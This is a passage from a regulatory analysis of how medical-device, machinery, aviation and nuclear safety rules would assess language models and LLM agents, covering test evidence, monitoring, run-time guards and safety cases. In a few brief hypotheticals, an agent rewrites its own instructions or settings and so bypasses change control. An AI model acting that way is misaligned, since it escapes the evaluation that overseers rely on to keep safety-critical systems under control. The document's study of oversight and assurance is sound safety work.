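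| Approval | What the reviewer examines | What it shows about a language model in the car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 process certificate | How the company manages safety work | Nothing about a particular model |
| Automotive SPICE rating | How mature the company's development processes are | Nothing about how often the model errs |
| ISO 26262 certificate for a processor | Development of the chip and its protection against faults | That the chip suits a given ASIL, not that the model will stop on request |
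| Approval under UN Regulation No. 185 | The safety case and safety management system for a vehicle type | That the authority accepted the driving system that contains it |

Automotive SPICE, the industry's scheme for rating development processes, has included machine learning since late 2023, according to Omnex. Because it rates the process, a supplier can earn a good rating and still deliver a model that does not stop when it should. A certificate under PAS 8800 would also mean little without the assurance argument behind it, including the conditions of use and the exact version of the model, because ISO sets no general error rate.

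The UN approval comes closest to certifying what the car does, but it covers only automated driving at level 3 and above. It does not cover a spoken lane-change command in a car the driver still supervises, even though a mistake by the model could move the car into the wrong lane.

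## Medical devices

A manufacturer can follow IEC 62304 without stating how often its software fails. ISO 14971 covers whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A language model can come closer to meeting these two standards than to meeting IEC 61508, mostly because they leave the hardest question, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, to the manufacturer and the regulator.

### How IEC 62304 works with ISO 14971

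Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer lists the hazards of the whole device, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, and compares the results with criteria it has set itself. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to design it out, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on warnings and instructions. If the risk is still too high and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit.

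As part of risk management under IEC 62304, developers identify how the software could contribute to each hazardous situation, define a control, verify it, and repeat the analysis when the software changes. For example, a language model that answers patients' questions about insulin might tell someone with low blood sugar to take another dose. The developer could add ordinary code that checks the last glucose reading and blocks that reply when the reading is low. The records would then link the hazard, its cause, the check, and the test of the check.

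Medical device standards are easier for a language model to meet than IEC 61508 because they have no table that converts risk into a required failure rate, and they let the maker weigh benefits against risks. For example, the maker of a model that misses 5% of tumours can argue that doctors without it miss 10% (invented figures). Under IEC 61508, a reactor's owner can't justify an unreliable safety shutdown by arguing that the reactor makes a better product.

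Device law requires more than either standard. The manufacturer must convince an authority or an independent body that the device is safe and performs as intended, and the IEC 62304 records are only part of the evidence.

### What compliance leaves unknown

The maker of an LLM device could produce most of the records that IEC 62304 requires.

| Part of IEC 62304 | What the maker can file | What stays unknown |
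|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Send patients with chest pain to emergency care" | All the ways a patient might describe chest pain |
| Architecture | A diagram with the model as one bought-in item | How the model decides |
| Detailed design (class C only) | The design of the code around the model | The design of the weights |
| Unit and system tests | A passed test for each requirement | How often the device fails on other inputs |
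| Risk management | A control and a test for each known cause | How often the control fails, and causes nobody listed |
| Configuration management | The model's name and the prompt's version | Whether the host has changed the weights |
| Problem resolution | A log of reported errors | Errors that no user noticed |

The biggest concession, in the third row, is that a manufacturer does not need a detailed design for the model if it treats the model as software of unknown provenance. Under Part 3 of IEC 61508, the missing design would stop the assessment.

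The largest gap is in testing, though the row on tests doesn't show it. Suppose testers write 50 messages from patients with chest pain, and the device sends all 50 patients to emergency care. IEC 62304 sets no minimum number of tests, so the manufacturer can record the requirement as verified. But as with the reactor's 50 emergencies, 50 passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6%, and only for similar messages. Conventional software can also be approved after too few tests, but a reviewer can read its code as well.

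A language model can meet IEC 62304 more easily, but compliance would show that the manufacturer dealt with the risks it had identified, not that dangerous errors are rare.

### The revision of IEC 62304 and the new testing standards

The second edition of IEC 62304 will probably not close this gap. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the July 2026 working draft puts its guidance on AI in an informative annex that adds no mandatory requirements. The design brief calls for rigour "commensurate" with the product's use, from pair programming at the lowest level to formal reviews at the highest. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the committee would next produce a second committee draft, with a final draft not expected until 2028.

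A more specific standard, IEC 63450, is being developed for testing medical devices that use AI. It builds on the testing requirements of IEC 62304, according to BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) records that it had become a committee draft for vote by July, when the German public enquiry opened. DIN's published scope includes locked models and models that learn under the manufacturer's control, and an annex covers continuous learning in the field. A hosted model that its supplier retrains fits none of these descriptions well.

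ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), it covers risks from data, bias, training and testing but does not change the requirements of ISO 14971. A manufacturer using it will therefore still set its own criteria. In March, IEC published a specification on managing data for AI devices (IEC, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, 2026). A standard on monitoring such devices after sale is at an early stage (IEC, *Post-market surveillance of machine learning-enabled medical devices*).

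CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the most concrete and the narrowest of these projects, describes test methods for software that analyses lung images. A committee can agree on what counts as a correct reading of a lung scan far more easily than on what counts as a correct conversation with a patient.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's digital health advisory committee met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices in general should submit, such as descriptions of the model, its data and its validation. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive.

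The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper, in August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The comment period closed in October with hundreds of responses (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

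The FDA would judge a function's risk by both how far it directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk. Sending everyone to hospital also counts as harmful. Covington points out that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would need.

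According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cites studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device framework. The proposed evaluation would resemble the way doctors qualify. The finished device, not the underlying model, would first take benchmark tests chosen from ten areas. These areas include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended purpose, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. For agents, they also include noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

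Next, the manufacturer would confirm the results in one or more of five ways:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers to real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, which the FDA might not require for every device.

A regulator would learn much more from these tests than from an IEC 62304 file. But the comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who recognises a heart attack in one question will recognise it in slightly different words, but has to test this for a language model. The FDA would also accept a language model as a judge of the answers if the model met the same standards of independence as a human expert. A model from a different company may not be independent enough, given the shared errors that Hossain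 and colleagues measured.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before approval can bankrupt a company. (It sells its services to such companies.) Monitoring is good at detecting gradual decline but poor at detecting rare, severe errors. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000 and clinicians review 1,000 of its 100,000 conversations each month. About ten patients a month get dangerous advice, and the chance that the reviewers see even one of those conversations is

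1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The FDA may also lack the legal power to require some of this monitoring, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

Public statements conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026), an American start-up, announced FDA clearance for the first medical software that uses patient-facing large language models. But after the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI.

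The FDA cleared a device called UpDoc on 23 December 2025. The clearance documents (FDA, 2025) describe an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and do not mention a language model. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's rules. By default, no dose change can exceed 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

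UpDoc used the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. UpDoc compared its device with d-Nav, a conventional insulin dose calculator. It submitted evidence from software tests under IEC 62304, cybersecurity tests and usability studies, but no clinical tests.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from patents and company statements that a language model handles the conversation and fixed code calculates the dose. If so, both the company and the spokesperson could be right, because the FDA may regard the product as a dose calculator with a voice interface. Innolitics also thought the announcement might refer to a newer clearance. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices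 that contain language models. Such tags would make these disputes easier to settle.

In UpDoc, code calculates the dose rather than the language model. This resembles the reactor agent behind a conventional trip, except that the trip has its own pressure sensor, while the dose calculator may depend on what the conversation software recorded. If a patient says 115 and the software records 150, the code will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong reading.

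FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* summarises the approved plan for future changes, which partly addresses this. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, and data from a new input method must match manually entered values exactly. That criterion works well for a glucose meter, which sends a number. For speech, the result depends on how many recordings the company tests, and 300 perfect transcriptions would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

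Other companies are at an earlier stage. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) is a company press release from late November about software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives the maker of a promising device closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but it does not authorise the device. The company notes that only 16% of designated devices have ever been authorised. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot programme lets some companies legally offer devices to patients without authorisation while they collect data. One of these companies has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

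### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no special category for language models. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. These classes are separate from the software safety classes A, B and C in IEC 62304. A private auditing organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above, and the manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation.

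Following IEC 62304 does not yet create a presumption of compliance with the regulation. According to the Johner Institute, European committees plan to prepare the necessary annexes alongside the second edition. Until then, manufacturers use the current edition as the accepted state of the art, and the outcome of an assessment depends heavily on the individual auditor, especially for hosted models.

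The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties for AI devices that a notified body must assess, though the EU has postponed them. These duties include risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate or require that a model's weights be interpretable. Like the other rules for medical devices, it could allow a language model on evidence that would not support a SIL.

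### Advising a clinician and adjusting an infusion pump

A language model could read a patient's chart and suggest a new insulin dose to a doctor. An agent built on the same model could read a glucose sensor and change the rate of an insulin pump every five minutes.

The first difference is the number of decisions. If the model makes a dangerous error in one decision in 10,000, a doctor who asks for ten suggestions a day will receive one about every three years. At that rate, the pump agent, which makes 288 decisions a day, will make one about every 35 days, and a hospital with 20 such pumps would have one about every 42 hours.

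The second difference is that a pump leaves less time to correct an error. UpDoc's default cap of 20% works well when the dose rises every few days, because four wrong increases would take more than a week to double the dose. If the rate changes every five minutes, four increases double it in 15 minutes. A pump would need a fixed maximum rate and a limit on the total dose per hour, both enforced by code that the agent cannot change. It would also need its own check on the sensor.

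A safe state may be hard to find. Stopping insulin for a few minutes is usually safe, but stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can be fatal. The fallback for such a drug would have to be a constant infusion rate or a simpler controller, with an alarm to alert the nurse.

The rules treat controlling an insulin pump differently from giving advice on insulin, though not always by much. In the FDA's proposed framework, the pump agent would be near the top of both scales, but advice on adjusting insulin is already high risk. Under European Rule 22, a closed-loop device that measures a patient and determines the treatment itself is in class III, the highest. Under IEC 62304, the pump software would be in class C unless protection outside the software made the risk acceptable. If the spokesperson's statement is correct, the FDA has not authorised any language model to adjust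 a pump.

### How often do clinicians catch the errors?

Manufacturers often cite a clinician's review as the control that makes an advisory tool safe. Harrison.ai, for example, stresses in its press release that a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. How well this control works depends on the share of errors the radiologist corrects.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

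| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and radiologists correct 46% of those errors, 2.7% of all cases still end up wrong. With HSE's ordinary figure for an operator, one failure in ten, only 0.5% would end up wrong. The experiment was small, used images instead of text, and may have encouraged trust by starting with ten correct suggestions. But a useful product would also encourage trust, since it would be right most of the time.

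According to Harrison.ai, its draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and on average they contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. ISO 14971 allows the company to count both as benefits, but neither figure measures the share of wrong drafts that radiologists correct. A radiologist who spends about half as long on a report may correct fewer wrong drafts.

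Patients are an even weaker check. The FDA considers patient-facing functions riskier because patients may not recognise a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Some clinicians also object to being the safety measure. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups have urged the FDA to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

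A manufacturer could ask the radiologist to record a finding before seeing the draft. This should reduce the model's influence, but it would lose much of the time the draft saves. The manufacturer could also measure the control directly by inserting known errors into drafts during simulated sessions. Clinicians would need to catch about 30 independent errors without missing any to support a claim that they miss no more than one in ten.

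## Machinery, aircraft and nuclear plants

EU machinery law allows machine learning in a safety function if an outside body assesses it. Europe's aviation regulator has proposed rules for models that stop learning once trained, which would at first cover only uses where a failure would do limited harm. Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States have jointly published principles for AI, but apply their existing rules to it. The three regimes barely overlap. EU machinery law excludes equipment that aviation law already covers, and machinery in nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

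### Machine learning in safety components

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, which can examine a sample of the design, approve the company's whole quality system or inspect a single unit. If the component is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only the component, not the whole machine.

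| Product | Can the manufacturer assess it alone? |
|---|---|
| A learning system that stops a robot when someone comes close | No |
| A conventional safety controller | Yes, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements |
| A robot arm run by a language model, with a conventional safety controller | Yes, for the arm |

In the last row, the language model is in the guarded role. The manufacturer still has to include its errors in the risk assessment.

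### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that a trained model counts even if it no longer learns, because it evolved during training and the results appear in operation. Most machine-learning safety components would then need an outside assessment, which is a service Intertek sells. Other parts of the Regulation suggest a narrower meaning that would exclude a frozen model, since it does not change after sale. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and the rules on control systems mention a learning phase.

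Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving makes little difference for some products. The robot prototype by Huang and colleagues uses a small neural network to find people in camera images. Even if that network is not self-evolving, the system is still a protective device that detects people. A manufacturer may assess such a device itself only if harmonised standards fully cover it, so without a standard for neural networks that detect people, it would need a notified body anyway. The definition matters more for a frozen network that monitors the load on a crane. That component is on the list only if it counts as self-evolving, so under the narrower definition its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body.

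The European Commission's guide to the regulation should help, but it is not legally binding and its AI chapter is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions by October 2026. The four chapters that the Commission's expert group approved in November cover other subjects.

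### What the notified body would check

The regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations, but it sets no failure rate. On a literal reading, a language model that misreads one instruction and injures someone has broken this rule. A general clause relaxes the rule where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, requiring the manufacturer to come as close as possible. Machine builders normally support such claims with ISO 13849 or IEC 62061, which reintroduce software requirements that a language model cannot meet.

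Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must meet extra requirements. They must not act outside their defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. Conventional limits can enforce a movement space, and a log of an agent's context would provide much of the record. A "defined task" is harder to enforce for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

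The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes itself. An agent that writes notes to itself could easily break this rule. The regulation also defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which a model's weights are not.

Changing the model later may not require a new assessment, because the change may not count as a "substantial modification". That term covers unplanned changes that create a hazard or increase a risk and also require certain new protective measures, such as a guard that affects the existing safety controls. Replacing a robot's language model with a more error-prone one might increase the risk without requiring a new guard.

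Robot standards add little on AI. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and sets requirements for safety functions such as protective stops, but it has no separate approval procedure for AI. A 2021 technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5, discusses how machine learning affects a machine's risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the draft revision of EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk assessment, includes the same material and addresses unintended "self-developing" behaviour. A manufacturer following the draft would have to consider this hazard but would still need to find a way to show that it is rare.

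### Safety components under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product that requires outside assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as automation or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

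This leaves the guarded role unclear. A language model that runs a robot arm is there to automate work. If it sends a bad command, the conventional stop should prevent an injury, but without that stop the arm could hit someone. The amended text does not specify whether to count the stop when judging whether the model's failure "would endanger" people. For the corresponding question, IEC 61508 sets a numerical limit on how low a failure rate an owner may claim for an ordinary control system. A manufacturer would have the best case for leaving the model out of the high-risk category if its hazard analysis assumed that the model often fails.

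The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026).

| AI system | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
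| Safety components of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

A manufacturer that sold a system of the same type and model before the relevant date may keep selling it until the design changes significantly. A new language model in the product would probably count as a significant change.

Because the Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped, the Omnibus stops the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight and incident reporting. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer will then, in principle, need only one conformity assessment. From January 2027 until the new requirements take effect, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply.

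The move may remove a useful duty. For products that the AI Act covers directly, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Commission does not have to reflect this article in machinery law. A robot maker would therefore have to negotiate for records that a medical device maker could demand from its model supplier under the Act.

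The batch reactor would probably be treated like the medical device. Its vessel is pressure equipment, and a trip that protects it would probably count as a safety accessory under EU pressure equipment law, which normally requires an outside assessment. If an agent replaced the trip, the Act's high-risk requirements would apply directly to the agent from August 2028.

The Official Journal cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions. It covers a company's quality management system, so a supplier could follow it and still sell a model that misreads an instruction such as "hold the feed". The Omnibus includes codes for the technologies a notified body may be approved to assess. One code covers generative AI and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI, but neither specifies how to test them.

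### EASA's levels and limits

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The agency sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people (EASA, 2026). The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI only processes information in the background | A program filters sensor data |
| 1 | The AI assists and a person decides | A model suggests the cause of a fault to a mechanic |
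| 2 | The AI decides or acts under human oversight | A system taxis the aircraft while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | The AI acts with little or no human involvement at the time | A cargo drone chooses where to land |

EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it applies to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation.

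In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that safety-related AI may not keep learning in operation, so companies must retrain models offline and release updates through documented change control. The agency will also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

### Learning assurance

Because nobody can trace a model's weights back to requirements, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which relies on evidence about the data, the training and the results:

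1. Define the system's operational design domain.
2. Show that the training, validation and test data represent that domain, and keep the datasets independent.
3. Train the model and test its accuracy on new cases and its robustness to disturbances.
4. Install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
5. Monitor its performance in service.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, describes this as a W-shaped process. It extends the usual V, in which each design step has a matching test, with another V for data and learning. Testing the installed model separately is sensible because a different processor can change its results.

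The operational design domain partly replaces traceability. An assessor who can't tell why a model gave an output can at least check that the conditions were within the declared limits. This works fairly well for a camera system that finds runways, since engineers can list the visibility, the angle of the sun and the types of runway. It works much less well for a model that reads free text from pilots or mechanics.

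The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other system. EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety but accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a trained model. EASA's position is reasonable for functions whose failure would cause limited harm, but it would be hard to defend for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing cannot show that such a function meets aviation's targets.

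EASA is also considering whether to give credit for accidents that an AI system prevents. Under the concept paper, as mefby describes it, a proven net safety benefit could lower the required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This approach is closer to the risk-benefit comparison for medical devices than to IEC 61508. The credit could help a warning system that would otherwise be too expensive to certify, but the benefit would have to be measured as carefully as the failures.

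### Are language models in scope?

EASA released that concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment in June 2026. EASA (2026) says it adds symbolic AI, Level 3, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to mefby, it also covers large language models and cautiously allows for off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality. Comments closed in August, and the paper is not binding. In September, EASA still listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

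Lufthansa has investigated a likely early use, a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, according to the agenda EASA published for an August 2025 event (EASA, 2025). EASA considers that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A mechanic would meet this condition by testing a suspect part before replacing it, instead of relying on the model's output.

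The first approvals will probably be for narrower systems. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to cover runway overrun alerts first and then traffic detection. A trainer at a flight school told Halldale that EASA does not expect Level 2 approvals before 2035. That is a second-hand planning date, not a legal limit, and EASA's proposal already includes requirements for Level 2.

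### The joint standard and the FAA roadmap

SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, have been writing a joint process standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. Drafts of the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, have limited the first edition to models trained offline by supervised learning. As in EASA's process, developers must control the data, describe the trained model precisely and show that the installed version matches it.

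America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use. It plans to start with low-risk uses, build on existing aviation practice and rely on industry standards where possible. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and use it.

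A frozen language model would count as learned AI under the FAA's distinction, but that does not bring it within the joint standard, whose scope also depends on how the model was trained. Developers usually train a language model first to predict unlabelled text, then on example answers, and often with reinforcement learning. Only the training on example answers is supervised learning in the ordinary sense, so much of the training could fall outside the standard. A camera network trained on labelled pictures of runways would fit the standard far better.

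When the AI component cannot meet these requirements, a manufacturer can still add a conventional monitor and backup, as in ASTM's run-time assurance practice.

### Nuclear plants

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators offer principles and do not approve or ban particular kinds of AI. They say scrutiny should increase with the consequences of a failure and with the AI's autonomy. Because the probability that an AI component will fail is hard to estimate, they want plants designed to stay safe when it does.

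They also expect developers to start from existing nuclear engineering practice, which is demanding for software in a safety system. ONR looks for evidence of "production excellence", which means that the developer followed suitable standards throughout, and "independent confidence-building", which means that other people checked the finished system, for example by statistical testing. Testers could run such tests on a language model, but its developer would have the same gaps in the development evidence as under IEC 61508. Because ONR expects both kinds of evidence, good test results would not fill those gaps.

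The numerical targets are also strict. A group of nuclear regulators that includes ONR is extremely cautious about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting even a claim of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, 20 times as many as the batch reactor's trip needs.

Redundancy would not solve the problem. A nuclear protection system often has four separate channels and shuts the reactor down if any two detect a dangerous condition. If all four ran copies of one model, they would share its faults. The NRC already requires operators to address such shared failures in conventional digital systems, for example with a backup that works differently from the main system.

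A model that changed itself would also be hard to reconcile with the rules on plant modifications. A US operator has to evaluate changes to the equipment described in its safety analysis, and needs NRC approval for those that exceed set criteria. An agent that rewrote its own instructions would bypass that evaluation.

Later work has mostly identified gaps. In October 2024, the Southwest Research Institute completed a review for the NRC of how well the agency's guidance fits AI. One recurring problem was that the guidance was written on the assumption that a person performs certain tasks. The review listed subjects to work on but did not explain how to approve a neural network for a protection system.

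Nuclear plants have started using language models for office work. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California announced in 2024 that it would use generative AI to search the plant's documents. The model has no connection to the reactor's controls, but a wrong search result could still affect safety if an engineer relied on it.

### Three answers compared

All three regimes are easiest to satisfy with a frozen model with a narrow task, especially if a conventional system can contain its errors. None of them has a failure target specific to AI.

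The three sectors differ most over models that keep changing. EU machinery law has a legal route for them if the changes cannot create a hazard. EASA's proposal rules out learning in operation, and nuclear change control allows little of it. The sectors also handle missing development evidence differently. EASA is writing a replacement based on data and test results, while the nuclear regulators keep their existing expectations and add principles for AI. EU machinery law leaves much of the judgement to a notified body, so a manufacturer can apply for an assessment of a language model from January 2027 even though nobody has settled what evidence would be enough.

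| | EU machinery | Aircraft (EASA) | Nuclear plants (Canada, UK, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Binding from 20 January 2027; AI additions due by August 2028 | Proposed rules and a draft concept paper | Existing nuclear rules, with joint principles for AI |
| AI admitted | Machine learning, including self-evolving systems | Supervised and unsupervised learning; draft guidance adds other kinds | No kind excluded in the joint principles |
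| Functions | Safety functions allowed | Levels 1 and 2, with limited criticality at first | Judged by consequence and autonomy |
| Evidence | Risk assessment and a notified body's assessment | Learning assurance, testing and monitoring | Existing engineering evidence, plus a design that tolerates AI failure |
| Learning in operation | Allowed if changes cannot create a hazard | Not allowed in safety-related systems | Hard to reconcile with change control |
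| Language models | Not mentioned by name | In the draft concept paper, under strict limits | No separate approval route |

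## The safety argument an assessor would need

When an LLM agent doesn't fit the prescribed techniques, its developer can still try to convince an assessor with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a type of assurance case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under IEC 61508, a safety case mainly supplements the prescribed techniques, whereas under the UN rules on automated driving it is the core of the evidence. For the reactor, the case is nearly complete if a conventional interlock guards the agent, but if the agent replaces the trip, the case fails at a step that engineers can pinpoint.

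### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the agent shuts the feed valve in at least 499 of 500 emergencies". Evidence is a record, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw all three as a tree in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

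The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. For the reactor, somebody might put "passed 1,500 simulated emergencies" directly under the claim about 499 in 500, without arguing that the simulated emergencies are like real ones.

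A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the argument connecting the two. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the defeaters and try to remove each one with more evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for two cases, one about a car's cruise control and the other about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts scored each defeater on how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One defeater was that nobody had analysed the inside of the cruise control's machine-learning system. It scored zero for "where" because it did not identify a specific claim.

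"The agent is a black box" is a weak defeater because it gives engineers little to act on. A more useful one would be "none of the 1,500 emergencies included a blocked pressure line, so the log does not support the claim about real emergencies". Engineers can respond by adding such emergencies or a second sensor.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance, and an independent assessment of that case. It has long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The developer must also define indicators that show during operation when an assumption in the case is no longer true. On the reactor, one indicator could be how often the agent triggers the interlock. UL 4600 sets no acceptable failure rate. It is mainly for vehicles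 that operate without human supervision, and there seems to be no public UL 4600 safety case for an LLM agent.

AMLAS, from the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template that engineers fill in with claims and evidence. Researchers have used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator and uses a small network trained only for that job. For a pretrained language model, the reactor's owner could complete four of the stages but would need the supplier's records for data management and training.

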